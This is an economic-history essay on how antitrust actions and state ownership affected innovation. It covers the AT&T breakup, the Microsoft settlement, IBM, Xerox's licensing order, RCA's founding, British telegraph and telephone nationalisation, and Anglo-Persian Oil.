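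The trial began in 1981. William Baxter, the Justice Department official in charge, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the administration to settle. Baxter believed that regulation gave a company reasons to monopolise. For example, Bell could not freely raise local telephone rates, but it could earn more in less regulated markets by using its local networks to keep competitors out.

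In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and the split took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance service, its equipment maker Western Electric, and Bell Labs. The local companies became seven independent regional companies, known as the Baby Bells, which had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of firms making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

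Watzinger and Schnitzer compared 232 narrow technology groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 related groups in which it had received fewer. Patenting followed similar trends in both sets of groups from 1970 until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's groups than expected from the trend in the related groups, with a 95% range of 7% to 31%. The increase was equal to 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6% of the American total.

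Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase. About half of it came from firms that already had patents in the same category of technology, and 37% came from firms that had never patented before. In 1956, by contrast, young and small companies made most of the gains. Established firms apparently had the necessary skills in 1982 but had lacked customers. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. Excluding Bell's patents, the number of technical subcategories with at least one new patent a year rose by about 9%.

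Other changes in the 1980s could also have raised patenting in these fields. A new FCC framework freed data services in 1980, software patents arrived in 1981, and a specialised patent appeals court opened in 1982. The estimated increase is 16% when software and data patents are excluded, so those fields do not explain most of it. Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, which suggests that they were not just filing more patents. Still, Bell had worked in many of the most promising areas of electronics, and a comparison with neighbouring fields can't fully rule out that those areas were about to grow anyway.

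Watzinger and Schnitzer looked for the same pattern after the Supreme Court upheld the division of Standard Oil into 34 firms in 1911. They found a 15% rise in oil-related patents, but their method may have selected fields that grew after 1911, which weakens the evidence. Early records often omit the patent owner's name, so they identified oil-related fields from patents filed between 1931 and 1940. A field that had grown since 1911 was more likely to contain such a patent.

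### Bell Labs after the split

Many people feared that the split would ruin Bell Labs. On the day it took effect, the *New York Times* warned that research funds might shrink and that the laboratory might turn from long-term research to product development. *Antitrust and Technological Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a dominant firm can invest in large, slow projects because it will receive all the benefits and need not worry about imitators. It adds that such a firm also has a reason to delay new technology that would compete with its existing products. In a working paper, Scherer (2005) concludes that secure monopolies tended to delay innovation.

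AT&T, for example, delayed the answering machine. Clarence Hickman developed one at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought people would use the telephone less if someone might record their calls.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the split's effect on Bell's own research by comparing Bell's successors with a "synthetic" Bell, a weighted average of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%) whose patenting had matched Bell's before 1982. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the synthetic Bell, a reduction of 24% compared with Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year, an increase of 37%. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that Bell concentrated on its more important work.

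AT&T's research budget rose from about $2 billion at the breakup to $2.7 billion in 1988, and a tenth of Bell Labs' budget still went to basic research. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later earned four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. The laboratory's president said it was turning ideas into products about 30% faster.

These facts are evidence against an immediate collapse in research, but they don't rule out a slow decline. Many of the scientists who did the prize-winning work in the 1980s had joined a laboratory built by a monopoly, and the patent data end in 1990. Basic research may take decades to produce useful results, and it often produces no patent at all. A laboratory could keep producing as many highly cited patents for years while starting fewer of the projects that might have mattered in 2010.

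The split also had a drawback for a government concerned with national strength, because American firms lost market share to foreign ones. In 1978 the United States exported $1.1 billion more telecommunications equipment than it imported, but by 1988 it imported $2.6 billion more than it exported. Watzinger and Schnitzer do not estimate how much of this was due to the split.

### Microsoft

In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to separate its operating systems from its other software after finding that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Appeals Court Revokes Jackson's Breakup Order* (2001), Jackson suspended the order during the appeal, so the split never took effect.

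A year later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2001), threw out the break-up order. CNNfn's *Court vacates MSFT ruling* (2001) reports that the judges agreed that Microsoft had a monopoly and had used illegal means to keep it. But the court said Jackson should have held an evidentiary hearing on the remedy and had not adequately explained his order. It also objected that he had talked to journalists about the case. The court narrowed the findings against Microsoft and sent the case to a different judge. Chief Judge Ginsburg later wrote that the new remedy had to be "tailored to fit the wrong". A break-up remained possible, but the government would have had to argue for it again.

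The Justice Department settled with Microsoft in November 2001. The company agreed not to punish computer makers for promoting rival software and to disclose the interfaces that its own programs used to work with Windows. It also had to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with servers. A three-person technical committee with access to Microsoft's source code monitored compliance.

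The European Commission imposed stronger terms on Microsoft in 2004. It fined the company €497 million, ordered it to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to work with Windows, and required it to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft lost its main appeal in 2007. Few customers bought the version of Windows without the media player.

*Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform* (Thatchenkery and Katila, 2022) examines how the American settlement affected public companies in five markets for the software behind corporate computer systems. Much of this software ran on Windows Server. Microsoft also sold software in these markets, with about 15% of sales in databases and developer tools and under 2% in the other three. If Microsoft had been holding competitors back, restraining it should have helped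 them mainly in databases and developer tools.

The study followed 66 firms from 1998 to 2004. After the settlement, annual patent filings rose by an average of 4.2 more per firm in Microsoft's two strong markets than among the other firms. This was a large increase, since the average firm in the sample filed five or six patents a year. The increase came from firms with less than 10% of their market.

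But their return on sales, which is profit as a share of revenue, fell by 9.1 percentage points relative to the other group. Thatchenkery and Katila also collected data on 3,684 new products and found no matching increase in product launches. Entry by new companies did not increase either; the number of private firms fell by about 30% in Microsoft's strong markets and 20% in the others.

Their explanation is that Microsoft had been helping these companies as well as blocking them. For instance, it had offered its own version of the programming language Java, which reviewers praised for speed and reliability. Investigators found evidence that Microsoft meant it to undermine versions of Java that worked on any system, and the company phased it out. Small firms then had to build or find such tools themselves. Firms that had launched many products before the settlement did not lose profit, which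 fits this account. Over ten years the loss became statistically undetectable, while the rise in patents lasted. The European orders came during those ten years and may have contributed to the longer-term results.

In *Antitrust paradox*, STVP's summary for general readers, Katila says profits fell "especially for the most innovative firms". The study supports this only tentatively. The estimated loss was larger among firms with high market shares, and neither group's result was statistically significant at the 5% level.

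The main doubt about the study is that it compares dozens of firms but only two markets in one group and three in the other, so anything else that changed in databases or developer tools after 2001 could look like an effect of the settlement. The technology crash of 2000 could also explain the results, but this is less likely because Thatchenkery and Katila found that the two groups had moved together before the settlement, including in 2000. The sample also includes only companies that were public both before and after 2001, so it omits firms that failed in between.

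### Separation or access

The remedies can't be ranked by these percentages, because the studies used different kinds of patents, comparison groups and periods. The details of each case are more useful for judging whether new ownership or better access for rivals caused the effects.

At AT&T, separation seems to have made access effective. Competitors had long complained that Bell shut them out despite the FCC's rules. A local company had a reason to obstruct other suppliers only while it belonged to the same group as Western Electric. The weak results in telephone equipment after 1956 are consistent with this explanation.

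But the 1982 settlement also imposed equal access and a ban on manufacturing, so the 19% measures the effect of the whole settlement. The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston, whom Watzinger and Schnitzer cite as critics, argue that further regulation would have been enough. The study cannot test that directly because no part of the country received equal access without the split. In their ProMarket article *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves write that the costs of a break-up can be enormous and that a government should split a company only if the benefits are substantial and no cheaper measure would achieve them.

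When IG Farben was broken up, each successor got a free licence to the old company's patents, so all of them could start from the same technology. Unrelated firms did not get these licences, yet their patenting rose strongly, so the licences can't directly explain most of the increase. Poege thinks that competition made the successors do more research, and that other firms then learned from it. Companies that had worked in the same technologies as IG Farben before the war increased their patenting most, while competing with its products made little additional difference.

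Poege takes this as evidence that the end of exclusion was not the main cause, because if it had been, the gains should have gone to firms that IG Farben had kept out of its markets. But this part of the study covers only companies that held patents before the war, so it would miss newcomers that IG Farben had excluded.

The Microsoft case, the only one of the three without a separation, shows that patenting can increase after a firm is placed under rules of conduct. It is less clear that access to Microsoft's interfaces caused the increase. The settlement opened the same interfaces to companies in all five markets, so something else must explain the difference between the groups, most likely how much each had to fear from Microsoft. After the settlement, the share of firms naming Microsoft as a competitor in their annual reports fell from 91% to 66% in the two markets where it was strong,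 but only from 66% to 60% in the other three. Microsoft also grew much more slowly in its two strong markets than in the others, at 5.4% compared with 19.3%. It may have acted cautiously because it had just escaped a break-up, regardless of what the settlement required.

### What the leader would have invented

None of the studies can observe what the dominant firm would have done if the government had left it alone. Thatchenkery and Katila do not try to estimate this. They excluded Microsoft from their sample, so their results could be correct even if the settlement led Microsoft to abandon valuable research.

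Poege compares IG Farben's successors with a synthetic company built from German electronics firms. Siemens and AEG, two of these firms, were the only German companies that patented on a similar scale. The two series moved together before the split, and the successors' series then rose above the synthetic company's. But the comparison is valid only if chemistry and electronics would have kept growing similarly through the 1950s, and Poege presents it as descriptive.

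The estimate for Bell has a similar weakness. IBM makes up almost half of the synthetic Bell, and the government dropped its break-up suit against IBM the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If IBM then became more willing to invest, the comparison overstates Bell's loss. It could also understate the loss, because it counts patents and cannot measure the value of inventions as important as the transistor that Bell might otherwise have made.

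The studies also do not measure how a break-up affects leading firms in other industries. A company that expects the government to split it up once it succeeds may invest less from the start, and comparing technologies after one break-up cannot detect this. Poege warns that a policy of repeated break-ups could discourage research even if each one had good results. West Germany adopted a competition law after the IG Farben break-up, but its government was committed to avoiding further break-ups, so German companies had less reason to expect the same treatment.

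## Case histories of IBM and Xerox

The studies of Bell, IG Farben and Microsoft measure what happened to invention after a government acted. They reveal less about why governments acted when they did, or what a state can do when the leading firm is foreign. IBM's history helps answer both questions because the United States, Japan, France and the European Community all had to deal with its lead in computers. Xerox's history concerns a single order that gave other companies access to its know-how as well as its patents, and Japanese companies gained the most from it.

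### IBM in the United States

Before it made computers, IBM led in punched-card machines, which offices used to sort and add up records stored as holes in cards. IBM leased the machines instead of selling them. In December 1935 Judge Woolsey signed a decree cancelling lease terms that had tied customers to IBM's own cards. IBM kept its lead, and the Justice Department sued again in January 1952. The two sides settled in January 1956, the same month as the Bell decree.

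The settlement, the U.S. District Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), was mainly about leasing. When IBM leased all its machines, customers had no used ones to resell and outsiders had little to repair. The settlement required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well, on terms not much worse for the customer than a lease. IBM also had to sell spare parts and train independent repairers. If the government later accused IBM of evading the duty to sell, IBM had to prove that it had complied.

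The decree also required IBM to license its patents on cards, punched-card machines and computers to anyone who asked, including patents it acquired in the next five years. IBM could charge a reasonable royalty, except on its existing card patents, which were free. For five years it also had to give licensees technical information, but only about punched-card equipment, not computers, and only for manufacture in the United States.

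Two further terms came close to structural separation. IBM had to move its data-processing service into a subsidiary with its own name, its own staff, and a board whose majority the court had approved. After seven years, it also had to give up any card-making capacity above half the national total, unless it could show the card business had become competitive.

The decree created businesses around IBM's machines but did not end IBM's dominance of the computer market. By the mid-1960s IBM made roughly 70% of the computers in use in the United States. The dealers and leasing companies that bought and sold IBM's equipment benefited most clearly from the decree. Tech Monitor reported that when IBM tried to end it in the 1990s, they were the most determined opponents of dropping IBM's duties to sell machines and supply parts. Most of the terms were still in force in 1994, according to the Trade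 Regulation Reporter's *United States v. International Business Machines*, and in July 1996 the Justice Department agreed to phase out the last of them over five years.

In January 1969 the department sued IBM a third time, now over computers. It wanted to break the company up, and its lawyers later said the case targeted predatory conduct that the 1956 decree did not cover. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for most of its software, training and engineering help, which until then had come with the hardware at no extra cost. Few customers had wanted to buy a program from an independent company while IBM gave a similar one away. The change helped the small market for packaged software grow into an industry.

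IBM may have made the change to weaken the government's case. But it had been reviewing its prices before the suit, and the cost of writing software was rising quickly, so it also had a commercial reason. No court ordered the separation, and IBM kept supplying its main operating systems with the machines.

The trial began in 1975. In January 1982 William Baxter, the official who settled the AT&T case, dropped the suit against IBM as without merit, and the government ended 13 years of litigation without an order. By then, smaller machines from other companies had taken much of the growth in computing, and IBM had been selling a personal computer for five months. The suit may have made IBM more cautious in the 1970s, but there is no way to know how it would have behaved otherwise. As the 1956 decree was ending, the Tech Monitor columnist Wiener wrote that hardly any users of IBM's machines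 still thought the company indispensable, except in the large corporations where it kept a firm hold. Wiener added that if this was the decree's purpose, it had worked, but that the decree could be given "excessive credit".

### States with no leader of their own

The American decree did little for a company that made computers in Tokyo or Paris, because IBM had to waive its foreign patents only for products that its licensees manufactured in the United States. Other governments had to find their own ways to press IBM.

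Japan controlled access to its market. IBM wanted to manufacture there through a wholly owned subsidiary, which required the government's permission under the foreign-investment rules of the time. Shigeru Sahashi, an official at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, told IBM that the ministry would obstruct its business unless it licensed its patents to Japanese companies for a royalty of no more than 5%. In 1960 IBM agreed to license its patents to the big Japanese electronics firms, and the government allowed it to manufacture in Japan.

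Nineteen years later Fujitsu overtook IBM in computer sales within Japan. The licences removed a legal obstacle, but Japan also limited imports, financed computer rentals through a jointly owned leasing company, and paid for research. Several Japanese firms had technology agreements with other American manufacturers, such as RCA. The licences did not supply know-how for later machines. In 1982 the FBI caught employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric paying for confidential IBM documents, and Hitachi pleaded guilty the following year.

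In the mid-1960s the United States held up exports of large computers that the French nuclear weapons programme wanted, at about the time the American company General Electric was taking control of Machines Bull, the main French computer maker. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which merged several small firms into a national champion, CII, and supported it with subsidies and public orders. CII built some of its first computers under licence from American designs. It never threatened IBM, and in 1976 the government let it merge with Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American. The plan's longest-lasting result was a public research institute for computing, now called INRIA.

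The European Commission, which enforced competition law in the European Community, formally charged IBM in December 1980 with abusing a dominant position. One complaint was that IBM withheld interface information, the details a rival needs to make a disk drive or a program work with an IBM mainframe. Every time IBM changed an interface, makers of compatible equipment lost months working out the new one.

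In August 1984 the European Commission suspended its case against IBM in return for promises. IBM would publish hardware interface details for its main computer line within four months of announcing a product, and would sell its processors without including a full set of memory. It paid no fine and admitted nothing. The promises lasted until 1995 and shortened the delay that makers of compatible products faced. Many of the companies that benefited were not European. Amdahl was American, and some of the European companies that sold IBM-compatible mainframes bought them from Fujitsu or Hitachi.

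### The Xerox settlement

Xerox's lead began with xerography, a way of copying with static electricity and dry powder that Chester Carlson invented in the 1930s. Larger companies refused the invention, including IBM, which turned Carlson down three times according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *SCM Corporation v. Xerox Corporation* (Second Circuit, 1981). The small company that later became Xerox took up the technology in 1947. In March 1960 it delivered its first 914, an automatic copier that used ordinary paper instead of the specially coated paper that rival machines needed.

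Xerox licensed other companies to make coated-paper copiers but refused to license plain-paper ones, and for ten years no other company sold a plain-paper copier. Its revenue rose from $47 million in 1960 to $1.7 billion in 1970. In 1971 it took about 95% of American revenue from plain-paper copiers and their supplies, and 86% of revenue from office copiers of all kinds.

In January 1973 the FTC issued a complaint against Xerox, objecting to its pricing and its refusal to sell machines outright, but above all to its patents. According to Goetz and Schwartz (2011), in *Industry structure investigations*, the FTC charged that Xerox had gathered so many patents, with such complex and obscure limits, that effective competition disappeared. A newcomer could not easily tell which patents a new copier would infringe. The FTC also wanted to cut Xerox's ties with its British and Japanese affiliates,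 Rank Xerox and Fuji Xerox.

Xerox offered a settlement in October 1974. The FTC accepted it, withdrew its acceptance after public comments, and approved a revised version in July 1975. Xerox admitted no violation and kept its affiliates. Its chief executive later said the company had settled so it could concentrate on its business again.

An FTC order, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1975), required Xerox to license all its office-copier patents, American and foreign, to almost any company in the world. The order included patents that Xerox applied for in the next three years or received in the next six. Xerox could delay licences for colour copiers by up to three years.

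Each licensee could choose three patents to use free. Xerox could charge 0.5% of the licensee's revenue from a product for each further patent, up to a limit of 1.5%, so the most it could charge on a copier that sold for $4,000 was $60. If a company licensed more than three patents, Xerox could ask for rights to the same number of the company's patents, but it usually had to wait at least four years to use them. This gave a small company with a good idea some time to profit from it before Xerox could copy it.

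For five years Xerox also had to hand over its written know-how, including blueprints, formulas, production methods, test standards and computer programs. The material had to be good enough for a skilled manufacturer to build and service Xerox's own copiers. Xerox had to start delivering it within 30 days, explain anything unclear in writing, and charge only its costs. But it could require licensees to keep the know-how secret and use it only for manufacture in the United States. It did not have to give any of it to IBM.

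The order also barred Xerox for ten years from buying other copier companies, acquiring exclusive rights to outsiders' patents in the field, or stopping its copier staff from leaving to work for a competitor. For five years, Xerox could not make the price of one model depend on whether the customer took another.

### Why Xerox lost its share

More than a dozen companies entered the American market for plain-paper copiers in the 1970s, including Kodak, Savin and SCM from the United States and Canon, Ricoh and Konica from Japan. Mamrak (2023) reports in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* that prices fell by more than 30% between 1972 and 1977. Xerox's share of net new placements, the machines added to those already in use, fell from nearly 100% to under 20%.

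That share exaggerates the loss of business, because it leaves out the many Xerox machines that customers were already renting. A small desktop copier may also count as much as a large machine that earns many times more. Xerox's total revenue reached $4 billion in 1975, more than twice the 1970 figure.

One reason to credit the order is that it removed the risk of a ruinous patent suit by Xerox. Xerox had sued IBM as soon as IBM launched a plain-paper copier in 1970, and sued Litton over another in 1972. After July 1975, any company could license Xerox's patents for a royalty of at most 1.5%. Mamrak also found that other companies built on the technology. Xerox's patents were cited more than similar patents from 1977 to 1979, and about 50% more in 1978.

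Mamrak mainly compares narrow technology classes where Xerox had held many of the patents with related classes where it had held few or none. Other companies filed about 160 more US patents a year than this comparison would predict, an increase of 1.4% in the affected classes. Many of those classes also cover products other than copiers, so the percentage for copiers alone was probably much higher. The estimate of 160 is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 315 patents a year. Xerox filed 16 to 30 fewer patents a year than a synthetic comparison company.

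One argument against the order is that competition began before it. IBM entered the market five years earlier without a licence, and others followed in the early 1970s. The fall in prices and share is measured from 1972, so some of it may have come before any company had a licence. Patents were also not the only obstacle. Van Dyk, a small American manufacturer, sued Xerox over both a "patent wall" and what it called a "rental only" market, according to the U.S. District Court's *Van Dyk Research Corp. v. Xerox Corp* (1979). Where customers expect to rent, a new company must pay for its machines long before the rent covers their cost.

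Japanese companies had also been working on their own designs for more than a decade. Ricoh acquired the Japanese rights to an Australian liquid-toner process in 1961. In 1965, Canon applied for the first patent on a method that avoided Xerox's, and it had a plain-paper copier on sale in 1970. On this view, Xerox would have lost its monopoly in the late 1970s whatever the FTC did.

Expiring patents explain Xerox's loss of market share less well than new designs do. Carlson's basic patent dated from 1942 and, under the 17-year term then in force in America, ran out in 1959. That was before the first 914 reached a customer, and Xerox still had no competitor for ten years. Later patents on improvements kept competitors out. About 95% of the patents on the list that Xerox published under the order were still in force in 1975. Hirakura's *Systematic Survey on Copier Technology in Japan* dates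 the expiry of Xerox's early patents to around 1985, long after the company's share had fallen.

New designs, however, did not always free a company from Xerox's patents. In 1978, after what it calls "various battles", Canon signed an agreement with Xerox that let each company use the other's patents. The order allowed companies to negotiate such deals outside its terms, so it is unclear whether the order led to this one. Canon's great successes, a much smaller copier in 1979 and a personal copier with a replaceable cartridge in 1982, came too late to explain the losses of 1972 to 1977.

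The order most likely sped up an entry that had already begun and made it safer, while the newcomers' own designs determined who did best. A single history can't establish much more than this. The timing of events can rule out explanations, as it does for Carlson's patent and Canon's later machines. Documents can show what officials wanted. The head of the FTC's competition bureau openly wanted Xerox to lose a large part of its market within a few years, according to a remark quoted in ITIF's *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025). But no record can show what Xerox's share would have been in 1977 without the order. Mamrak's comparison of technology classes fills that gap for patents but not for prices or market share.

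The FTC obtained these terms by consent, and a court might have refused them. SCM sued Xerox separately for refusing to license its patents to SCM, and a jury put the damages at $37.1 million, which antitrust law would have tripled. The Second Circuit decided in 1981 that SCM should get nothing, because none of Xerox's patent conduct had contributed to an antitrust violation. The FTC's case was different, though, since it relied on another statute and included other complaints.

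### Whether forced licensing helps foreign rivals

ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours policies to strengthen American technology companies, considers the order a national mistake. It says Xerox's American market share fell from around 95% to under 14% within four years, and that Japanese companies took most of the share it lost.

Mamrak's results support part of this. Japanese companies account for most of the extra patents, about 120 of the 160 a year. They also filed more in Japan, so they were not simply registering old inventions in a new market. The gains went to established firms with patents in fields close to Xerox's, and start-ups had no measurable gain. The estimate for American applicants is about 25 extra patents a year, with a range from a loss of about 40 to a gain of about 90, so the data do not rule out a modest American gain.

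The legal terms did not favour Japan, and the know-how clause favoured factories in the United States. Strategy seems to have made the difference. IBM and Kodak went after the large, fast machines on which Xerox made its money. The Japanese companies built small, cheap ones for offices that Xerox had barely served, according to Charles River Associates' *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), in which the consultancy summarises research by Mamrak, who now works there. American firms also earned something from these machines. The U.S. District Court's *SCM Corp. v. Xerox Corp* (1978) notes that SCM was by then selling two Japanese-made copiers under its own arrangements.

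Mamrak, writing for general readers, argues that American customers benefited enormously from lower prices and better copiers, whoever made them. That is a good defense of the order if the government wants competition, but a poor one if it wants to keep a technology away from a foreign state, because the order gave the same patents to every company that applied.

A government can limit who benefits from licensing. The United States licensed German chemical patents only to American firms, and Bell's foreign licensees got patent rights without technical help. Such limits work best for know-how, which a firm can share with some companies and not others. A patent is already public, so a foreign company that is technically ready, as the Japanese copier makers were, needs only permission to use it.

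### How long the leads had lasted

The dates below are approximate for IBM, which overtook its main American competitor in computers around 1955 or 1956.

| Episode | Start of the lead | First formal step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and IBM's punched-card machines | By 1935 | Suit that led to the 1935 decree on leases, after an unknown time | Second decree in 1956, after at least 20 years |
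| United States and IBM's computers | Mid-1950s | Suit in 1969, after about 13 years | Suit dropped in 1982 |
| Japan and IBM | Mid-1950s | Permission to manufacture withheld in the late 1950s, within a few years | Patent licences in 1960, after about 5 years |
| France and IBM | Mid-1950s | Plan Calcul in 1966, after about 10 years | Merger of CII in 1976 |
| European Commission and IBM | Mid-1950s | Charges in 1980, after about 25 years | Promises in 1984, after nearly 30 years |
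| United States and Xerox | 1960 | Complaint in 1973, after nearly 13 years | Order in 1975, after 15 years |

Japan was by far the quickest. The ministry could withhold permission that IBM needed, without having to prove that IBM had broken any law. France did not need a court either, but it had to build a competitor from weak firms, and it could not do that quickly, even by spending money. The competition authorities took longest because they had to wait for conduct they could call illegal and then argue about it for years.

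By that time the technology had often changed. When the 1956 decree made IBM share its manufacturing know-how for punched-card machines, computers were already beginning to replace them.

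## Case histories of state ownership and control

A government that treats a technology as a matter of security or public service can intervene without waiting for illegal conduct, whereas the competition authorities waited for it before acting against IBM and Xerox. Governments have stopped a sale, taken shares, bought whole industries and seized networks, even though the firms involved had broken no law. The owners' compensation and the length of state control varied widely.

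### Radio and the founding of RCA

In 1919 the American company General Electric (GE) made the best machine for sending radio signals across an ocean, the Alexanderson alternator. The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), Marconi offered about $3 million for 24 transmitters, and added $1 million for development costs when GE asked for royalties instead.

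The US Navy had run the country's radio stations during the First World War. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted to keep them, but Congress would not give the Navy a monopoly. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and naval officers feared that it would dominate long-distance radio as well if General Electric (GE) sold its alternator, a long-distance radio transmitter, to the British Marconi company. On 7 and 8 April 1919, Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met GE's directors in New York. They brought no legal order, but Bullard appealed to the directors' patriotism and told one of them, Owen Young, that President Wilson wanted an American radio company. The directors broke off the sale.

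GE had spent over $1 million on a machine that nobody else could buy. Young and the officers planned a new company with a federal charter and a monopoly on long-distance radio. Daniels hesitated to sign without consulting Congress, so GE went ahead without the charter.

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which General Electric (GE) incorporated in October 1919, needed the stations and patents of American Marconi, in which the British Marconi company held a large stake. One government agency had already refused American Marconi a ship-maintenance contract because it could not swear that Americans owned most of its shares. *A New and Powerful Wireless Company* (Wireless Age, 1919) reprints a circular in which American Marconi's president told shareholders of a "very strong and irremovable objection" within the government. The government paid nothing for the takeover. The British directors,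 who thought Congress might legislate against them, sold their shares to GE in September, and other shareholders could swap each share for one preferred and one common share in RCA.

RCA's articles allowed only US citizens as directors and limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock. Bullard attended board meetings for the government at RCA's invitation. A later assessment that Reason quotes calls American fears exaggerated, because Britain's economy was weak and Marconi's network no longer had a formidable technical lead.

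GE's patents were not enough for a complete radio system. Several companies held rights in the three-element vacuum tube, which amplifies weak signals, and none could legally make it without the others. During the war the government had accepted responsibility for infringement. In January 1920 the Navy urged GE and AT&T to find a remedy, and that July they agreed to license each other's radio patents. Westinghouse joined a year later and took 40% of RCA's manufacturing. GE took the other 60%, and RCA did the selling.

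The Navy had expected RCA to license any reputable manufacturer. Instead, RCA refused to sell tubes to rival radio operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained in December 1920, and Young asked for patience. The Navy had an observer on the board but no shares, charter or contract it could use to force a change. When Americans started buying home receivers in large numbers in 1922, RCA sued companies that made sets without a licence, and Congress asked the FTC to investigate.

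The Justice Department sued RCA and other companies in 1930. The U.S. District Court's consent decree, *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), required GE and Westinghouse to take their people off RCA's board, most of them within ten days, and to give up nearly all their RCA shares within three years. The two companies had to pass half the common shares to their own stockholders within three months, so those investors kept the shares' value even though the companies lost control of RCA. The decree also barred the companies from treating their patent licences as exclusive. The agreements it listed included one that GE and AT&T had made in July 1920 at the Navy's request.

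RCA, now independent, kept buying important patents and licensing them to the industry, earning more than $20 million a year in royalties according to Television Digest (1958). To settle another antitrust suit in October 1958, it opened some 12,000 existing patents free to almost everyone and put its 100 best colour-television patents into a pool, which was free to companies that had no colour patents or contributed the ones they had. It also had to license, at reasonable royalties, the radio patents it acquired over the next ten years, and to supply technical information at about cost, according to a Justice Department statement reprinted in Television Digest.

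This second decree changed less than its size suggests, because RCA's royalties had dropped to almost nothing a year earlier, after the company settled with the manufacturer Zenith and offered most licensees new terms. The arrangement that the Navy had started in two days of meetings took nearly 40 years to undo fully, and the alternator was long obsolete by then.

### British telegraphs and telephones

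Private companies ran Britain's inland telegraphs until 1870. Chambers of commerce complained about the price of messages, and newspapers joined the campaign for a state service. The Telegraph Act 1868 let the Post Office buy the companies, and the Telegraph Act 1869 gave it a monopoly on inland telegrams.

The owners did well. The terms reprinted in *Den norsk-skotske Kabel* allowed the three main companies to sell for twenty times their annual net profit. Six companies received a total of £5.7 million. Meyer (1907), in *The British State Telegraphs*, reports that ministers expected to pay $3.5 million for some of the railways' rights in the business and ended up paying at least $10 million.

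Meyer, a critic of public ownership, blames Parliament for the state telegraph service's poor finances. The official who planned the purchase had forecast that running costs would take 51% to 56% of revenue, but they averaged over 92%. The service briefly covered its interest around 1880. MPs then cut the price of a telegram almost in half and raised wages under pressure from the staff, who could vote. Before the 1906 election, postal workers got nearly 450 of the 670 winning candidates to promise an inquiry into their pay.

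The public sent far more telegrams after nationalisation, with traffic rising from 6.8 million in 1869 (Grace's Guide, *Postal Telegraphs*) to 92 million in 1902–03 (Meyer). Traffic had also grown quickly under private ownership, so nationalisation can't explain all of the increase. Voters may also have wanted a public service to cut its prices, even if that ruined its accounts.

The telephone reached Britain in 1877 and threatened the telegraph network that the state had recently bought. The Post Office went to court, and in December 1880 the judges ruled that a telephone was legally a telegraph and that a telephone conversation was a telegram. According to BT Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008), the two sides then compromised, because the telephone companies held the patents and the Post Office held the right to carry messages. The companies could operate under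 31-year licences expiring at the end of 1911.

Before its licence ended, the National Telephone Company had absorbed most of the other telephone companies, and the Post Office had bought its long-distance lines. The state took over the rest on the day the licence ended. The company claimed £20 million, according to *Telephone Transfer* (Rangitikei Advocate, 1913), and arbitrators awarded £12.5 million. They valued the plant at its construction cost less depreciation. According to *National Telephone Company* (Press, 1913), a 1905 agreement had ruled out almost any payment for goodwill or future profits.

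The state paid much less for the telephone system than for the telegraphs, relative to what it received, because the telephone company held a fixed-term licence. Its owners had only wires and switchboards to sell, whereas the telegraph owners had sold a business with no end date. The fixed term also gave the company little reason to build as 1911 approached, so the 1905 agreement required it to maintain and develop the system. The network remained state-owned under the Post Office and then British Telecom until the government sold a majority of British Telecom's shares in 1984.

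### Anglo-Persian Oil

In 1914 the British government bought a stake in a weak oil company because its competitors had too much power over the market. The Royal Navy had built warships that could burn only oil. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Navy, told the House of Commons that two giant groups, Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell, dominated the world's supply, and that the Navy was paying more than double what it had paid for oil a few years before. Hansard (1914), the record of the debate, shows that Churchill presented this as a problem of price, arguing that in war Britain could get all the oil it wanted if it paid enough and controlled the sea.

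Anglo-Persian, later British Petroleum (BP), had rights over a huge area of Persia but was nearly bankrupt, according to BP's *Our history*. The Navy had intended only to sign a long supply contract, but that would make the company valuable, and Churchill asked, "why should not the State share in the advantage which we created?" Parliament approved £2.2 million, nearly all of it for new shares. The money went into pipelines and equipment, with none used to buy out existing shareholders. The state got a 51% stake and two directors with a veto.

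The Treasury promised in a letter of May 1914 to use the veto only on general policy, such as naval and foreign affairs, a sale of the company, the control of new drilling, or sales of oil to foreigners. The letter was not legally binding, but it seems to have worked. Moore, a Treasury official, noted in January 1988 that the company's latest share prospectus described it as a business that had always been run privately.

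The British government sold its BP shares mostly when it wanted cash. Its holding reached 68.3% in 1975, after the Bank of England rescued another oil company that owned BP shares, according to Hansard (1978). In 1977 the government sold 17.3% of BP for about £560 million, as part of a package agreed with the International Monetary Fund. In October 1987 it offered its last large block of shares for sale and, at BP's request, ended its special rights.

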